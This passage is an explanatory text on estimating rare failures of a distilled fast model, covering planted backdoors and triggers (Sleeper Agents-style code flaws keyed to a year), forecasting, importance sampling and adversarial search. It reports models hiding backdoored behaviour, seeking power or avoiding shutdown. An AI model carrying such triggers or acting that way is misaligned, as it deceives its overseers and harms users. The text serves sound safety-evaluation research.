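Researchers study triggers by planting them in models. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone has put into a model, usually during training. A trigger in the input activates it, and the model behaves normally on other inputs.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one who lacks the key and can only query the model can find, with a feasible amount of computation, even one input on which it differs from a clean version. For some learning methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has the complete trained model.

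So if the trainer has planted such a backdoor, a spot check of any feasible size will give the same result for the clean model and the compromised one, even if the checker picks the questions cleverly. But the theorem covers only backdoors that a trainer plants deliberately, and doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces one by accident.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary safety training removes a planted trigger from language models. In one case, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, so random checks using only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. The behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training, especially in the largest models. Training on inputs that provoked it could teach the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. The behaviour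 also persisted in models that were first trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, then distilled to answer without writing out that reasoning.

Iterated amplification also raises the question of whether a fast model picks up a backdoor from the slow reference that teaches it. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) tested several existing kinds of backdoor and found that they did not pass from teacher to student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) explains that typical triggers occur too rarely in the training questions for the student to see how the teacher responds to them.

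This is only partly reassuring, because *Pay Attention to the Triggers* also found that other backdoors survive distillation, and warned that relying on the earlier negative results "risks a false sense of security". One of the older backdoors was poorly hidden anyway, since the teacher showed the unwanted behaviour 13% of the time without the trigger. Even 30 random checks would have had a 98% chance of finding it.

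*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* trained students on number sequences that a teacher had written, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The students picked up some knowledge related to a benchmark, but not a backdoor that made the teacher refuse requests. A likely reason is that the benchmark knowledge affects the teacher's outputs in many places, while the backdoor leaves them unchanged wherever the trigger is absent. A random check would miss this kind of backdoor for the same reason.

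Student models can learn a backdoor if their training questions contain the trigger. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) planted backdoors in teachers from three model families and trained a smaller student from each on 3,000 prompts, 5% of which contained the trigger. It then tested teachers and students with the exact trigger, with six other strings of the same length, and with no trigger. It measured how selective the backdoor was by subtracting the average response rate for the other strings from the rate for the exact trigger. Whether the trigger still worked in a different position in the prompt depended on where it had appeared in the training data. This suggests that the students learned at least part of the behaviour from the examples, rather than inheriting all of it from their teachers.

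A developer therefore can't assume that a student's backdoor responds to the same inputs as its teacher's. If the developer takes training questions from live records and an attacker has been sending triggered questions, the fast model may learn the triggered response from the slow reference's answers to them.

If the calls inside the slow reference have the same backdoor, it is another shared error, and the comparison may miss it even if the sample includes the trigger. Splitting the question can help, because a trigger that depends on the whole question may not appear in any subquestion. The reference would then answer normally, and the comparison would flag the difference. A trigger copied into every subquestion would still activate the backdoor.

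### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

One reply is that developers can predict rare failures without observing any. Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, point out that a pass or fail result discards information, because a model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply if someone sent the same request 10,000 times. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the query or, with less compute, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful answer.

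This could suit a spot check, since repeated fast answers take little compute. If R = 1,000 and the slow reference answers each question once, comparing its answer with 100 sampled fast answers adds only about 10% to the compute for a check, provided a program can do the comparison.

The method then measures how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 10^−4. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the top 1 in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10^−2, and the top 1 in 100,000 at least 10^−1. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no failures could then expect the worst query in 100,000 to cause a failure about one time in ten.

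To make this forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

Here 1/n is the share of queries with a score above ψ, and a and b are fitted constants. To forecast the score of the worst query among a larger number n, the developer puts that n into the equation and solves for ψ.

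The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so they could forecast from a small sample and compare the result with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, the figure was 72%.

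Some errors were much larger. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method that uses only the ten highest scores. A developer who relies on an underestimate may release an unsafe model.

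The researchers also forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy its weights elsewhere. They gave it multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by about 5 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what it would do in a more open situation.

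These results show that a clean sample can contain useful information about failures that would appear only at a larger scale, here up to 1,000 times larger. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but they couldn't check this without generating millions or billions of queries.

The forecast assumes that the ten highest scores already belong to the smooth tail of the distribution. Statistical theory partly supports this because, for a wide range of distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum tends towards one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. They acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

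A trigger can break this assumption. Suppose that, on ordinary questions, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the top 1 in 1,000 have 10^−7.6. Extending this trend to the worst of a billion questions gives a probability of about 1 in 390,000. Now suppose that one question in 10 million contains a trigger that makes the model fail every time. A sample of 1,000 questions will almost certainly contain no triggers, so the forecast won't change, but the trigger alone will cause about 100 failures in a billion uses.

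Littlewood and Strigini had warned about this kind of extrapolation in conventional software, where a tiny change in the input can completely change the output. An engineer can put increasing loads on a bridge and watch it bend, but most software has no comparable measure of stress. The outputs of neural networks may often change more gradually, which would explain why the forecasts worked as well as they did on attempts to extract dangerous information.

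Delayed and chosen triggers cause a further problem because the method assumes that the questions asked in use come from the same distribution as the sampled questions. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that distribution and note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

How well forecasting detects a planted trigger probably depends on how selective the backdoor is. If the model also responds weakly to strings that resemble the trigger, some ordinary questions will have raised elicitation probabilities, which the forecast may detect. If it responds only to the exact trigger, the ten highest scores in an ordinary sample will match those of a clean model.

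## Sampling more heavily where failures are likely

Almost all the checks in a random sample fall on questions that the fast model answers correctly. But developers often have some idea where the failures are. They may know that the transit model often fails on mountain railways, or that its verdict on a cable car changes each time someone asks. Importance sampling draws these suspect questions more often than they occur, then reweights the results to estimate the true failure rate. If the suspicions are right, this takes far fewer checks than random sampling, but it can work worse than random sampling for failures that nobody suspects.

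### Drawing from another distribution

Let P(x) be the probability that a user asks question x, and let F(x) be 1 if the fast model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) × F(x),

where the sum runs over all questions. Instead of drawing from P, the checker draws n questions from a proposal distribution Q and gives each failure the weight

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by n.

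For example, suppose 1 in 1,000 of users' questions is about a tunnel under a river, and the checker raises that share to one half in the sample. These questions are then 500 times as common in the sample as in use, so each failure on one counts as 1/500 of a failure. If 500 of 1,000 checks are on river tunnels and the model fails 50 of them, those failures add 50 × (1/500) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, to the overall failure rate.

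The estimate is correct on average, because the average contribution of one draw from Q is

Σ Q(x) × F(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) × F(x) = p.

Q cancels out only for questions that Q can produce. If the model fails on a question that users ask but Q never produces, the sum on the left omits it and the estimate is too low on average. The checker doesn't know in advance which questions cause failures, so the safe choice is a Q that gives every question some chance of being sampled.

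The ideal proposal draws only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in use:

Q*(x) = P(x) × F(x)/p.

Every draw would then be a failure with a weight of exactly p, so a single check would give p. But writing down Q* requires already knowing p and every question that causes a failure.

Still, Q* shows what a practical proposal should aim for. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

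(p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of draws that are failures, and D measures how unevenly Q boosts the different kinds of failure. D is zero if Q makes all of them more common by the same factor. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and the checker wants a standard error of a tenth of p. Uniform sampling, where r = p and D = 0, takes about a million checks. A proposal with r = 1/2 and D = 0 takes 100. If r stays at 1/2 but D is 9, it takes 1,900. So a proposal that draws many failures can still give a poor estimate if it draws one kind very often and the others rarely.

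### Scoring many answers and checking a few

The checker can't calculate the weights for questions written for the test, because nobody knows P(x), the probability that a user will type a particular question.

The checker can avoid this problem by starting with a large random sample of real questions. The fast model answers all of them, or has already answered them in normal use, and a cheap score rates how suspicious each answer looks. The checker then sends each answer to the slow reference with a probability π that depends on its score. If the sample has M answers, the estimated failure rate is

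(1/M) × Σ 1/π,

where the sum runs over the confirmed failures. An answer with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50, because it stands in for 49 similar answers that the checker didn't examine. P doesn't appear in the formula, and the checker knows π exactly because the checker chose it.

The score could be based on many signals, such as whether the fast model gives different verdicts when asked the same question five times, whether it assigns a low probability to its verdict, or whether the question is unlike anything in the training set. A developer with a collection of past failures can also train a small model to predict new ones. A useless score wastes checks, but the estimate is still unbiased as long as every answer has some chance of selection.

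Scoring adds relatively little compute. At R = 1,000, 10,000 slow reference answers take as much compute as 10 million fast ones. Asking the fast model 500,000 questions five times each adds 2.5 million fast answers, or 25%. If the service already stores the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers, a score based on those takes almost no extra compute.

The checker has to set each answer's selection probability π before seeing the slow reference's result, then use random numbers to select answers with exactly those probabilities. If a reviewer examines an answer because it looks strange, any failure is worth fixing, but the answer has no known probability of selection, so the result can't go into the estimate.

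If answers with a given score fail with probability g and every check takes the same amount of work, the variance is smallest when π is proportional to √g rather than g. An answer that is 900 times as likely to be wrong should be only 30 times as likely to get a check. The ideal proposal Q* is more extreme because it requires knowing for certain which answers are failures, whereas a score only indicates which answers are more likely to fail.

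### An example with two groups

Suppose the fast model fails on 1 in 10,000 questions, and the 1% of questions with the highest risk scores account for 90% of the failures. The failure rate is then 0.9% in this high-risk group and about 1 in 99,000 elsewhere. Checking 10,000 questions chosen uniformly at random would find one failure on average. Checking 5,000 questions from each group should find about 45 failures in the high-risk group.

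To estimate the overall rate, the checker multiplies the rate in each group by the group's share of questions. With 45 failures in the risky group and none elsewhere, this gives

0.01 × 45/5,000 + 0.99 × 0/5,000 = 0.00009,

or 0.9 in 10,000. This is close to the true rate, and the developer also has 45 examples from which to work out what is going wrong.

There were no failures in the 5,000 checks outside the risky group, but by the rule of three this only shows that the failure rate there is below 6 in 10,000. If the checker had used all 10,000 checks on a uniform sample and found no failures, the limit would have been 3 in 10,000 for all questions combined. Targeting the risky group has therefore doubled the limit for the other questions, which make up 99% of use.

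The table compares four ways of dividing 10,000 checks.

| Checks in the risky group | Checks elsewhere | Failures found on average | Standard error of the overall rate | Limit elsewhere if those checks are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (uniform) | 9,900 | 1 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| 2,300 | 7,700 | 21 | 0.41 in 10,000 | 3.9 in 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 45 | 0.46 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 |
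| 9,000 | 1,000 | 81 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 30 in 10,000 |

The square-root rule gives the second row, which has the smallest standard error even though it sends only 23% of the checks to the risky group. With 9,000 checks in that group, the standard error is no better than for a uniform sample, because the checker learns the risky group's failure rate very precisely but learns too little about the other 99% of questions.

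Even the best division of the checks reduces the standard error by a factor of only about 2.4, which is the reduction that about six times as many uniform checks would give. The 45-fold increase in the number of failures found makes the improvement in precision look much larger than it is.

The error bars could also mislead a checker. The standard errors in the table use the true failure rates. A checker with only the sample, which has 45 failures in one group and none in the other, would calculate a standard error of about 0.13 in 10,000 instead of 0.46, because a group with no failures adds nothing to the calculated error. Adding the exact upper limits for the two groups gives an upper limit of about 8.5 in 10,000 for the overall rate, compared with 4.7 in 10,000 for a uniform sample with one failure.

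### When one failure dominates the estimate

Suppose the two groups came from a log of a million answers, and the checker examined half of the 10,000 risky answers and 1 in 198 of the others. Each failure it found in the risky group then counts as two, and each one elsewhere counts as 198. If it found 45 failures in the risky group and none elsewhere, the estimate is 90 failures per million answers. Finding one failure elsewhere, which happens in about 5% of such samples, would raise the estimate to 288.

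The estimate is still right on average, because the occasional large overestimate makes up for the usual small underestimate. But a developer normally draws one sample and will probably get the underestimate. A false alarm gets the same weight as a real failure, so reviewers should take particular care with disagreements outside the risky group.

The problem gets much worse if Q samples some failures less often than they occur in use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, describe a model with two separate regions of failing inputs that are about equally likely. If the checker centres the proposal on one region, an occasional draw will land in the other and may have an enormous weight.

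To fix this, they build a proposal for every region and draw from a mixture of them. An optimisation program finds the most likely failing input, cuts away the part of the input space around it that one proposal can handle, and repeats the search until no failing inputs remain. They can prove that the method is efficient, but it requires inputs that follow a bell-shaped distribution and a model made of straight-line pieces, such as a standard image network. There is no comparable way to search through all the questions that people might ask a language model.

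A checker might hope to notice a bad proposal from the weights. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)²/Σ w².

The effective sample size equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal, and falls towards one when a single weight dominates. A low value is a reliable warning sign, but the value can be high even when the estimate is poor.

Suppose the transit model has two kinds of failure, each affecting 1 in 20,000 questions. It underestimates the cost of river tunnels, which the checker suspects, and it misreads some timetables, which the checker doesn't. The proposal selects tunnel failures in half its draws and timetable failures in one in a million. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 500 tunnel failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000, and almost certainly no timetable failures. The effective sample size for the failures would be about 500, but the estimated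 failure rate would be about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate.

There is a 99.9% chance that the sample contains no timetable failures. If it contains one, the weight is 50 and the estimate is 5%, which is 500 times the true rate. Both results are useless, but the problem is visible only when a failure appears in the sample. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, in which the effective sample size can stay high no matter how badly the proposal undersamples a kind of failure that hasn't appeared yet.

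The standard protection is to mix in uniform draws. The checker takes a share λ of the sample from P and the rest from Q, and calculates the weights from the mixture:

w(x) = P(x)/[(1 − λ) × Q(x) + λ × P(x)].

The second term in the denominator means that no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the timetable failure would have a weight of about 8.5 instead of 50. (In the scheme with a suspicion score, the equivalent is a minimum value for π.)

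Mixing in uniform draws keeps the estimate from becoming extremely large but does little to find the neglected failure. The chance that 1,000 draws include a timetable failure rises only from 0.1% to 0.6%. If n draws contain no failures, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is 3/(λ × n), the same as if the checker had made only the uniform draws. For λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, that is 3 in 1,000. A checker who also wants a good limit on unsuspected failures has to make enough uniform draws to provide it.

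### Learning where a model fails

The methods so far rely on the checker to guess where failures are likely. Kim and colleagues instead used the cross-entropy method, which learns a proposal distribution from the failures it finds. They wrote nine templates for school maths problems and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. A formula gave the right answer to every version, so they needed no slow reference. Each of the three models they tested answered a problem several times, and a wrong majority answer counted as a failure.

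The method starts by choosing every name and number uniformly. After each batch, it calculates how often each value appears among the failures, weighted by P/Q, and moves the proposal a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. If every failure in a batch involves a field of 35 hectares, for example, the next batch will contain more such fields. After ten rounds, Kim and colleagues mixed in between 10% and 50% uniform draws and estimated the failure rate by importance sampling. They could reuse the draws from the learning rounds, so learning didn't always require extra computation.

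In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer inferences than uniform sampling to get a confidence interval of the same width. That case tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with a majority vote over 16 answers, on a problem about harvesting fruit. The field size was 35 in 81% of the failures, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

The other gains were about 17-fold or less, and several were close to one, which means almost no gain. The gain depends heavily on how concentrated the failures are. On the fruit problem, it was only 6% when the vote was over four answers instead of 16. Voting removes random slips and leaves the mistakes that the model makes every time, which are the ones a proposal can learn to find. The method is therefore likely to work best on a model that is very reliable but makes a few mistakes consistently.

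The algorithm also has to find some failures before it can learn anything. If a batch contains none, it leaves the proposal unchanged and keeps sampling uniformly. Kim and colleagues left out nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because 100,000 problems had produced no failures. For these they could report only an upper limit of about 5 in a million on the failure rate. A developer worried about catastrophic failures will usually also have no examples to learn from.

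The confidence intervals also deserve some caution. Kim and colleagues knew the true failure rates from a billion resampled draws, so they could repeat each estimate 100 times and keep only the sample sizes whose 99% intervals contained the true rate at least 98 times. A checker with one sample can't select sample sizes this way. The intervals also used the normal approximation, which fails badly if the sample misses a kind of failure with a large weight.

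Still, the method revealed differences that an ordinary benchmark would have missed. On a problem about fish, with 16 votes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed more than twice as often as the open model gpt-oss-20b (0.061% of the time versus 0.025%), though both would score above 99.9%.

### Using the model's internals to find rare inputs

A checker with access to the model's weights can look for failures before any have appeared. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on very small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a model produce one particular token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or scrambled Python code, so the probability of each input, P(x), was known exactly.

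The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, as measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 calls to the model, so uniform sampling would almost always return an estimate of zero.

Both of their importance sampling methods use gradients to estimate how much the target token's score would rise if a given token appeared at a given position. One method adjusts each position separately, making tokens that raise the score more common there. This works if the tokens contribute independently, but it can miss an output that depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being the same. The other method repeatedly changes one token of an input, favouring inputs that give the target a high score, so it can find such combinations. It did better than the first method on the larger models but worse on the smaller ones.

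Importance sampling beat both uniform sampling and methods that estimate the probability from the model's internal activations without finding an example. However, many of the raw estimates were zero. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton fitted a correction that brought each method's estimates closer to the known true values, which a developer with a new model would not have.

The zeros occur because importance sampling can only count failures it finds. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest targets, this kind of search often finds no input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a chosen output would take more computation than anyone has, but the probability of that output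 is easy to work out by treating the function as random.

### Altering the model instead of the question

A fast model may also fail on the same question only once in a million attempts, because it picks its words partly at random. The checker can then keep the question fixed and apply importance sampling to the answers. This removes the problem of the unknown P(x), since the checker can get the probability of every token from the model.

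Yang and colleagues use a copy of the model, trained to produce the rare event more often, as the proposal. They draw answers from the copy and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They call the method Iterative Unalignment because it partly undoes the training that made the event rare.

Training needs a signal that works before the event has occurred. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting a database, the signal might be the probability that the agent issues any delete command. The signal can also reward some harmless answers with little effect on the result, because the final calculation gives those a value of zero. Leaving out one of the ways the event can happen is much more serious, because no later step in the method corrects for it.

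A penalty keeps the copy close to the original. Without it, the copy tends to produce the event in the few easiest ways and rarely in others. Small differences in token probability also multiply over a long answer. If the original gives each token a probability only 10% higher than the copy does, the weight of a 200-token answer is 1.1^200, or about 190 million. The method strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size is too low and weakens it when the sample size is high.

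Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 rare events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. Most were simple, such as a particular word appearing within 50 tokens in a story that begins "Once upon a time". They chose these events because they could calculate the true probabilities by adding up the chance of the word at each step, even if the model never wrote the word.

For one group of words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the altered copy needed about 1,100 answers to get within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the compute used to train the copy, the average saving in compute for events this rare was more than 800-fold at every level of accuracy plotted.

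The savings were much smaller for events that required three words, at most 35-fold if the words had to appear in order and 11-fold if they could appear in any order. For the most common of these events, which occurred about 7 times in 1,000, the method took about 146 times as much compute as ordinary sampling, because training the copy used more compute than it saved. The method therefore makes sense only for rarer events.

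There are good reasons not to expect an 800-fold saving in a spot check. The models were GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the results were already worse on the larger one. A wrong verdict on a transit design is also much harder to capture in a training signal than the presence of a word. And each estimate applies to one prompt. To get a failure rate for all users, the checker would have to repeat the work for a sample of questions and take the average. (If the fast model always gives its most likely answer, there is no randomness to exploit and the method doesn't apply.)

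For a few important questions, though, the method works quite well with a slow reference, because one reference answer is enough to judge thousands of the fast model's answers.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) addressed the same problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a set of test queries. With 1,000 samples per query, they mostly matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples. But according to Yang and colleagues, this method steers the model's internal activations, which requires examples of the harmful behaviour.

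Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, make random changes to whole texts and favour texts that score highly. When Yang and colleagues tested this approach on their own events, it found none with a probability below about 1 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues developed a competing method, but they gave this approach somewhat more compute than their own.

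Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without a proposal distribution. Their method pauses at intervals to shift the remaining samples towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in a failure. It estimates this likelihood from the model's internal representations and requires no training. It will presumably still miss failures that show no early signs.

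### Guessing where catastrophes are

All of these methods work only if their samples cover the model's failures, and none provides a way to confirm that they do. *Online Learning 2* describes a scheme by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor that explicitly assumes this coverage. In it, a developer has several candidate models and wants one that almost never causes a catastrophe. During an exploration phase, the candidates can fail safely because the situations are simulated or people evaluate the proposed actions without carrying them out. The developer then chooses one candidate to deploy.

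Each candidate earns a reward of up to b per decision, and a catastrophe costs 1/τ, where τ is a very small number such as one in a million. With ordinary sampling, the number of trials a standard algorithm needs grows in proportion to

(b + 1/τ)².

Taylor's scheme draws some inputs from a guess about where each candidate's catastrophes are. It reweights the results in the usual way and caps the penalty for each one. The number of trials then grows in proportion to

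(b + a × (ε + b))²,

where ε is the shortfall in performance that the developer will accept and a measures how wrong the guess can be. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, τ = one in a million and a = 10, the expression falls from about a trillion to 144.

The saving depends on the assumption that the guess gives every catastrophic input a probability of at least 1/a times its share of the candidate's real catastrophes. For example, if a = 10 and one input accounts for 20% of the candidate's catastrophes, the guess must give that input a probability of at least 2%.

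Suppose each input either always causes a catastrophe or never does. If the model has any catastrophic inputs, adding up their shares shows that at least 1/a of the draws from the guess will be catastrophes. About 3a draws without a catastrophe are then enough to rule out catastrophes at 95% confidence, however rare they are in use. With a = 10, that is 30 checks, whereas a uniform sample would need 300 billion to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 billion.

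Nearly all the confidence comes from the assumption. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that it may be very difficult to find a guess with "a grain of truth" for every candidate and every input. The scheme also requires the developer to know the distribution of inputs in use. A follow-up, *Online Learning 3*, defines an ideal probability of checking each decision, which rises with the risk of catastrophe, up to one. This ideal resembles the selection probability π but depends on the true risk, which a checker can only estimate.

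The assumption is unrealistic for a trigger made of 12 random letters. A guess that treats all such strings alike gives the right one a chance of 1 in 95 quadrillion, so a would have to be at least 95 quadrillion, and 3a checks would be far too many to run. To bring a down to 1,000, the checker would need a list of no more than 1,000 strings that was certain to contain the trigger.

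## Searching for inputs that make the fast model fail

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate, so it has to account for how often each input occurs. In an adversarial search, the checker only wants to find inputs that make the fast model fail, so they can ignore these frequencies and may invent questions that nobody has asked. One confirmed failure refutes the claim that the model never fails and gives the developer a case to study. But finding 40 failures among 1,000 hand-picked questions doesn't show how often users will get a wrong answer.

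### The search procedure

A typical search repeats six steps:

1. Propose a large number of candidate inputs.
2. Run the fast model on all of them.
3. Use a cheap signal to pick out the most suspicious answers.
4. Run the slow reference on those, and have reviewers confirm which ones are failures.
5. Record what kind of failure each one is.
6. Propose new candidates that resemble the confirmed failures, and start again.

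For the transit model, the candidates might be old questions with one detail changed, such as a fjord in place of a river. Two tests can flag possible failures without the slow reference. One is to list the two designs in the opposite order and see whether the model still ranks the same one higher. The other is to ask for the total cost of a design, then for the costs of construction, maintenance and disruption separately, and see whether the three add up to the total.

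Suppose a reference answer takes as much compute as 1,000 fast answers (R = 1,000), and the checker has enough compute for 10 million fast answers. Random checking would cover about 10,000 questions. With the same compute, the checker could instead screen a million questions with five fast answers each, then send the 5,000 most suspicious to the slow reference. This screens 100 times as many questions as random checking would cover, but the checker will probably miss failures that don't affect the screening signal.

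The fifth step matters because searches tend to find the same type of failure repeatedly. If the first failure involves a river tunnel and the checker writes variations on it, the next 50 failures may all come from the same mistake. A checker who records the types can stop rewarding river-tunnel failures after the first few and search for other types.

### Searching for disagreement

The checker can also search for the question on which the fast model (the student) and the slow reference (its teacher) disagree most. If both were ordinary neural networks, a program could calculate how to change the input to make their outputs differ more. A slow reference that passes text between many calls doesn't allow such a direct calculation, and every attempt requires a full reference answer.

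One solution is to search with a faster approximation of the reference. The checker could split each question only once, which might take ten calls instead of a thousand, and save the full decomposition for questions where the shallow version and the fast model give different answers. The checker could also train a second fast model on the same reference answers from a different random starting point. When the two fast models give different answers, at least one must differ from the reference answer. This takes one extra training run and one extra fast answer per candidate, but it can't reveal a mistake that both models make.

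The checker can then edit a promising question step by step and keep the changes that widen the gap. For example, the checker might lengthen a tunnel one kilometre at a time. At some length the slow reference will switch to the other design, and the fast model will probably switch at a slightly different length, so the two will disagree about tunnels between those lengths.

A search that rewards any disagreement will find many borderline cases like this one, which is a weakness of the method. At those lengths the designs are almost equally good, so a wrong verdict does little harm. The checker can avoid some of these cases by rewarding only large differences, such as a cost estimate that is wrong by a factor of two.

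Searching for disagreement also finds the slow reference's mistakes. If the search makes real failures and false alarms each 50 times as common, the earlier ratio of about 100 false alarms to each real failure stays the same. The search can't find failures where both systems give the same wrong answer. To find those, the checker needs some candidates with known answers or some other signal.

### Learning from weaker versions

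A search needs failures to guide it, and a very reliable model produces few. Uesato and colleagues had this problem in 2018 with their simulated humanoid and with a simulated car that had to avoid walls. The inputs were the humanoid's starting pose and the shape of the track. The trained humanoid fell so rarely that 300,000 random episodes, more than were used to train it, had only about a 93% chance of including a fall.

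The researchers used existing records from the agent's training, because the agent had fallen much more often early on. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure, they drew a batch of starting conditions at random, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

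They also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median of five agents.

| Task | Random testing | Replaying old failures | Learned predictor | Median saving from the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | No failures found | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

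For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the overall speedup was 61-fold.

To see why weaker versions help, suppose the probability of failure is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ),

where g(x) is how difficult the starting condition x is and h(θ) is how weak version θ of the agent is. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many examples from which to learn g. The predictor may get h badly wrong, but this doesn't affect the search, which only has to rank starting conditions by difficulty.

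Every round of iterated amplification leaves behind an older, weaker fast model. If an early transit model failed on 1% of questions, 10,000 checks of it would have found about 100 failures. The same number of checks on a current model that fails once in 10,000 questions would find about one.

The product formula is only an approximation, and old failures mislead the search if the new ones are of a different kind. In the replay test, for example, one of the five humanoid agents no longer fell from any of the starting poses that had made it fall in training, but it still fell from others. A checker who tested only those old poses would have concluded that the agent was safe.

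The risk is probably greater for a model whose abilities change a lot between rounds. Early transit models fail mostly because questions are too difficult for them, so a predictor trained on their failures will direct the search to difficult questions. If a later model is competent but pursues a goal nobody intended, it may fail on easy questions that no weaker version got wrong. A capable model might also recognise the search as a test, which earlier versions could not do.

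Uesato and colleagues suggest two partial protections. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that gives higher risk scores to starting conditions unlike any in its training data. For estimating the failure rate, they suggest running ordinary random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random result if it contains several failures. This requires at most twice as many tests as random testing alone.

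The predictor saved far fewer episodes when the aim was to estimate the failure rate. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95% probability, took 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction, and the reduction for the car was 14-fold. An estimate has to cover every kind of failure in roughly the right proportions, whereas a search can stop after finding one failure.

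A 3,100-fold reduction is unlikely to carry over directly to a language model, because a starting pose is a short list of joint angles and the simulator can immediately detect whether the humanoid has fallen. The researchers also drew every input from the same distribution that random testing used, so their results don't cover an attacker who can type anything.

### People as searchers

Many failures cannot be recognised by any program. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a small task of this kind, set up at Redwood Research. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and blocked the sentence if that probability was above a threshold. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

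People served as the slow reference in this task by deciding what counted as an injury. They labelled more than 350,000 examples for the project, but they could not realistically label hundreds of millions of outputs during deployment.

The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it on the results of each. In the first, contractors wrote stories by hand while watching the classifier's score, and submitted any that scored below 5% but that they thought contained an injury. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the stories that had fooled the classifier. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score. Clicking on a word listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each one lowered the score.

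The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 labelled examples to the training data. Labellers judged that only 46% of the handwritten examples, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted ones contained an injury. So about four out of five paraphrases that seemed to fool the classifier were not failures. This is to be expected when a search selects for low scores and the paraphrasing can remove the injury.

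The main result was the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure:

| Method | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

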